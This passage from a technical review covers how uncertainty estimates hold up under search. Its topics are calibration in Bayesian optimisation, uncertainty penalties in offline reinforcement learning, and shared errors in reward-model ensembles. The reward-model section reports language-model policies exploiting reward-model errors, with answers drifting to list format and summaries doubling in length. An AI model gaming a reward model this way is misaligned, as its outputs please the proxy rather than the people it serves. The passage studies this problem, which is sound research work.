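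Foldager and colleagues then multiplied every $\sigma$ by constants from 0.01 to 100. Small changes did little harm, but regret rose quickly once the calibration error passed about 0.08. For the same calibration error, underestimating uncertainty did less harm than overestimating it, because expected improvement behaves more like random search as $\sigma$ grows.

They attribute the failure of recalibration to small samples. Even for a perfect model, the share of $N$ outcomes that fall below the predicted median has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. With ten outcomes this is 0.16, so recalibration can easily alter a model that needed no correction.

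Other studies report benefits from calibration. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) found better optima with recalibration, but averaged its results over only five runs. In *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026), the best method on 47 test functions included a step that reduces overestimated variances. This is compatible with Foldager and colleagues' experiments, in which overestimating uncertainty did more harm than underestimating it.

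Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of surrogates in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* and found that the better-calibrated ones tended to search worse. Across 15 surrogates, the correlation between calibration error and regret was negative on all nine tasks, from −0.88 to −0.08. But these correlations again mix different types of model. The Gaussian processes had the best calibration but ranked promising molecules badly.

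Their more direct experiment kept the surrogate fixed and changed only whether the search used the surrogate's uncertainty. For covalent organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, the regret was 0.88 when the program followed the best predictions and 6.13 when it used expected improvement. On two other chemical tasks, Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible version of the surrogate at random and follows its best prediction, did better than following the surrogate's best predictions for all 11 neural-network surrogates. Whether using the uncertainty helped depended on both the task and the formula that used it.

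A high correlation over all candidates can hide errors in ranking the best ones, as it did for the same porous materials. A low-compute simulation had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the high-compute one. Yet measuring the candidates it ranked best left a regret of 4.52, compared with 0.41 for the best surrogate. Only 2 of the 608 materials were within 1% of the optimum, so a few ranking errors at the top were enough to miss them.

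### Learned simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. When real trials are expensive, developers can train the policy inside a simulator learned from recorded data. Training in the simulator favours actions whose results it overestimates. A common defence is to subtract a multiple of the simulator's uncertainty from the reward. This works only if the uncertainty is high for those overestimated actions.

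In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues tested this directly for six penalties on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first correlated each penalty with the simulator's true error on data recorded under other policies. Then they trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose success the simulator overestimated most, and replayed the steps of those policies in the real environment. The table shows the Spearman correlations for four of the penalties.

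| Penalty | HalfCheetah, recorded data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, recorded data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance from any network | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

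The ordinary test overestimated the correlation for HalfCheetah but was about right for Hopper. Optimisation doesn't always weaken the correlation, but no one could have told from the recorded data alone which robot would be affected.

A good rank correlation also wasn't enough to choose a penalty. The ensemble's variance and standard deviation ranked errors almost equally well, but as a penalty the variance never worked well on Hopper and gave large improvements on HalfCheetah. Because the training program subtracts the penalty from the reward, the differences between penalty values matter as well as their order.

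Newer methods differ on whether to keep such penalties. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) cites a high correlation between error and epistemic uncertainty as the reason for using them, but warns that inaccurate uncertainties make the policy worse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) omits the penalties, as its title indicates.

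A penalty can also fail because prediction error is the wrong thing to penalise. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that steers around fixed and moving obstacles with an incomplete view of them. Penalising ensemble disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Disagreement was high where the robot's next position was hard to predict, but often the robot was not about to hit anything there. The correlation between disagreement and collision risk was only 0.108. A small network trained on past collisions reduced the collision rate to 14%, and a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced it to 1%.

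With 200 trials per setting, the rise from 26% to 34% could be due to chance, but the disagreement penalty clearly did much worse than the other two. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in position can cause a sudden large loss.

### Reward models with shared errors

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they train against a reward model, or sample many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. On ordinary test data, all 25 had nearly the same accuracy. But when one model picked the best of many answers, models from other pretraining runs gave its choices much lower rewards.

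Averaging five models from different pretraining runs therefore helped. On one summarisation task, summaries chosen using the average beat the original model's in 90% of cases, compared with 85% for those chosen using a single reward model. Averaging did not remove errors that all five models shared. After training against the ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, and summaries in another task doubled in length. Subtracting the models' standard deviation from their average usually worked no better than the plain average. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

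Afrin and Shihab put this into a formula. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error that is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

If five judges share an error with variance 1 and each adds an independent error with variance 0.25, their average error has a variance of 1.05, but their disagreement is only 0.20. If they share no error and each has an independent error with variance 1, their average error has a variance of 0.20 and their disagreement is 0.80. The second group's average is far more accurate, even though its members disagree four times as much.

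The judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared part of the error. If every judge overrates an answer by 1, the scores are identical to those for an answer that really is better by 1. Searching makes this error more harmful. If the average error has variance $v$ and is roughly Gaussian, the highest score among $K$ answers overstates that answer's quality by up to $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. For 32 answers, this limit is 2.7 in the example with shared error and 1.2 in the one without it.

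They also tested five real judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had a correct answer among the 32. A rule that penalised disagreement between judges reached 10.8%, a difference well within sampling error. However, averaging the judges' scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than using a single judge did.

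Other recent work supports the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, enlarging the ensemble leads to a policy fitted to that bias. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive three rules from a single formula: averaging the rewards, taking the lowest reward and penalising variance. The formula uses only the stated distribution of rewards, so if that distribution comes from an ensemble, none of the three rules can correct an error that all the members share. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises answers unlike the language model's typical ones, which could catch shared errors on strange answers but not on ordinary-looking ones.

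### Testing a score under search

Correlation is arguably still useful as a quick first filter. Lu and colleagues did not need to train policies against two of their six penalties to see that these had almost no relation to error on HalfCheetah. Wang proposes rejecting any penalty whose correlation with the harmful outcome is below 0.3 or whose AUROC is below 0.65, a rule that would have excluded ensemble disagreement in the robot experiment.

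The reply is right about scores that fail badly, provided the test uses the outcome that matters. But a fixed cutoff is risky for numerical errors. If correct standard deviations vary by only 20% of their mean, their correlation with error has a ceiling of 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.3 would reject them. A score can also pass the filter and still fail to flag rare overrated cases like the 50 in the opening example.

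The analyst can look for those by measuring cases that the optimiser selects, as Lu and colleagues did. In the opening example, a random sample of 20 candidates would include no overrated ones 90% of the time, while nearly all of 20 candidates with predictions above 4 would be overrated. Selected cases often have similar uncertainties, which lowers the highest correlation they can achieve, so the analyst needs to simulate a new reference value. The analyst should also average the errors with their signs, because a search favours errors in one direction. An optimiser that keeps learning will move on to new cases, so the analyst has to repeat the test.

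The most direct test compares the final result of the search with that of random choice. Comparing it with a search that uses the predictions but ignores the uncertainties shows whether the uncertainties add anything. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) applies this kind of test to a language model that predicts how fast programs will run on graphics chips. It compares a search that measured only the quarter of candidates the model ranked highest with a search that measured every candidate it generated. The selective search matched or beat the full search on four of six tasks and came within 7% on the other two.

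Such comparisons need many repetitions because a single search can succeed by luck. Lee and colleagues searched fixed sets of candidates with known values, which made it practical to repeat every search 20 times. Their ranking of surrogates still needs confirmation in a working laboratory, where the values aren't known in advance.
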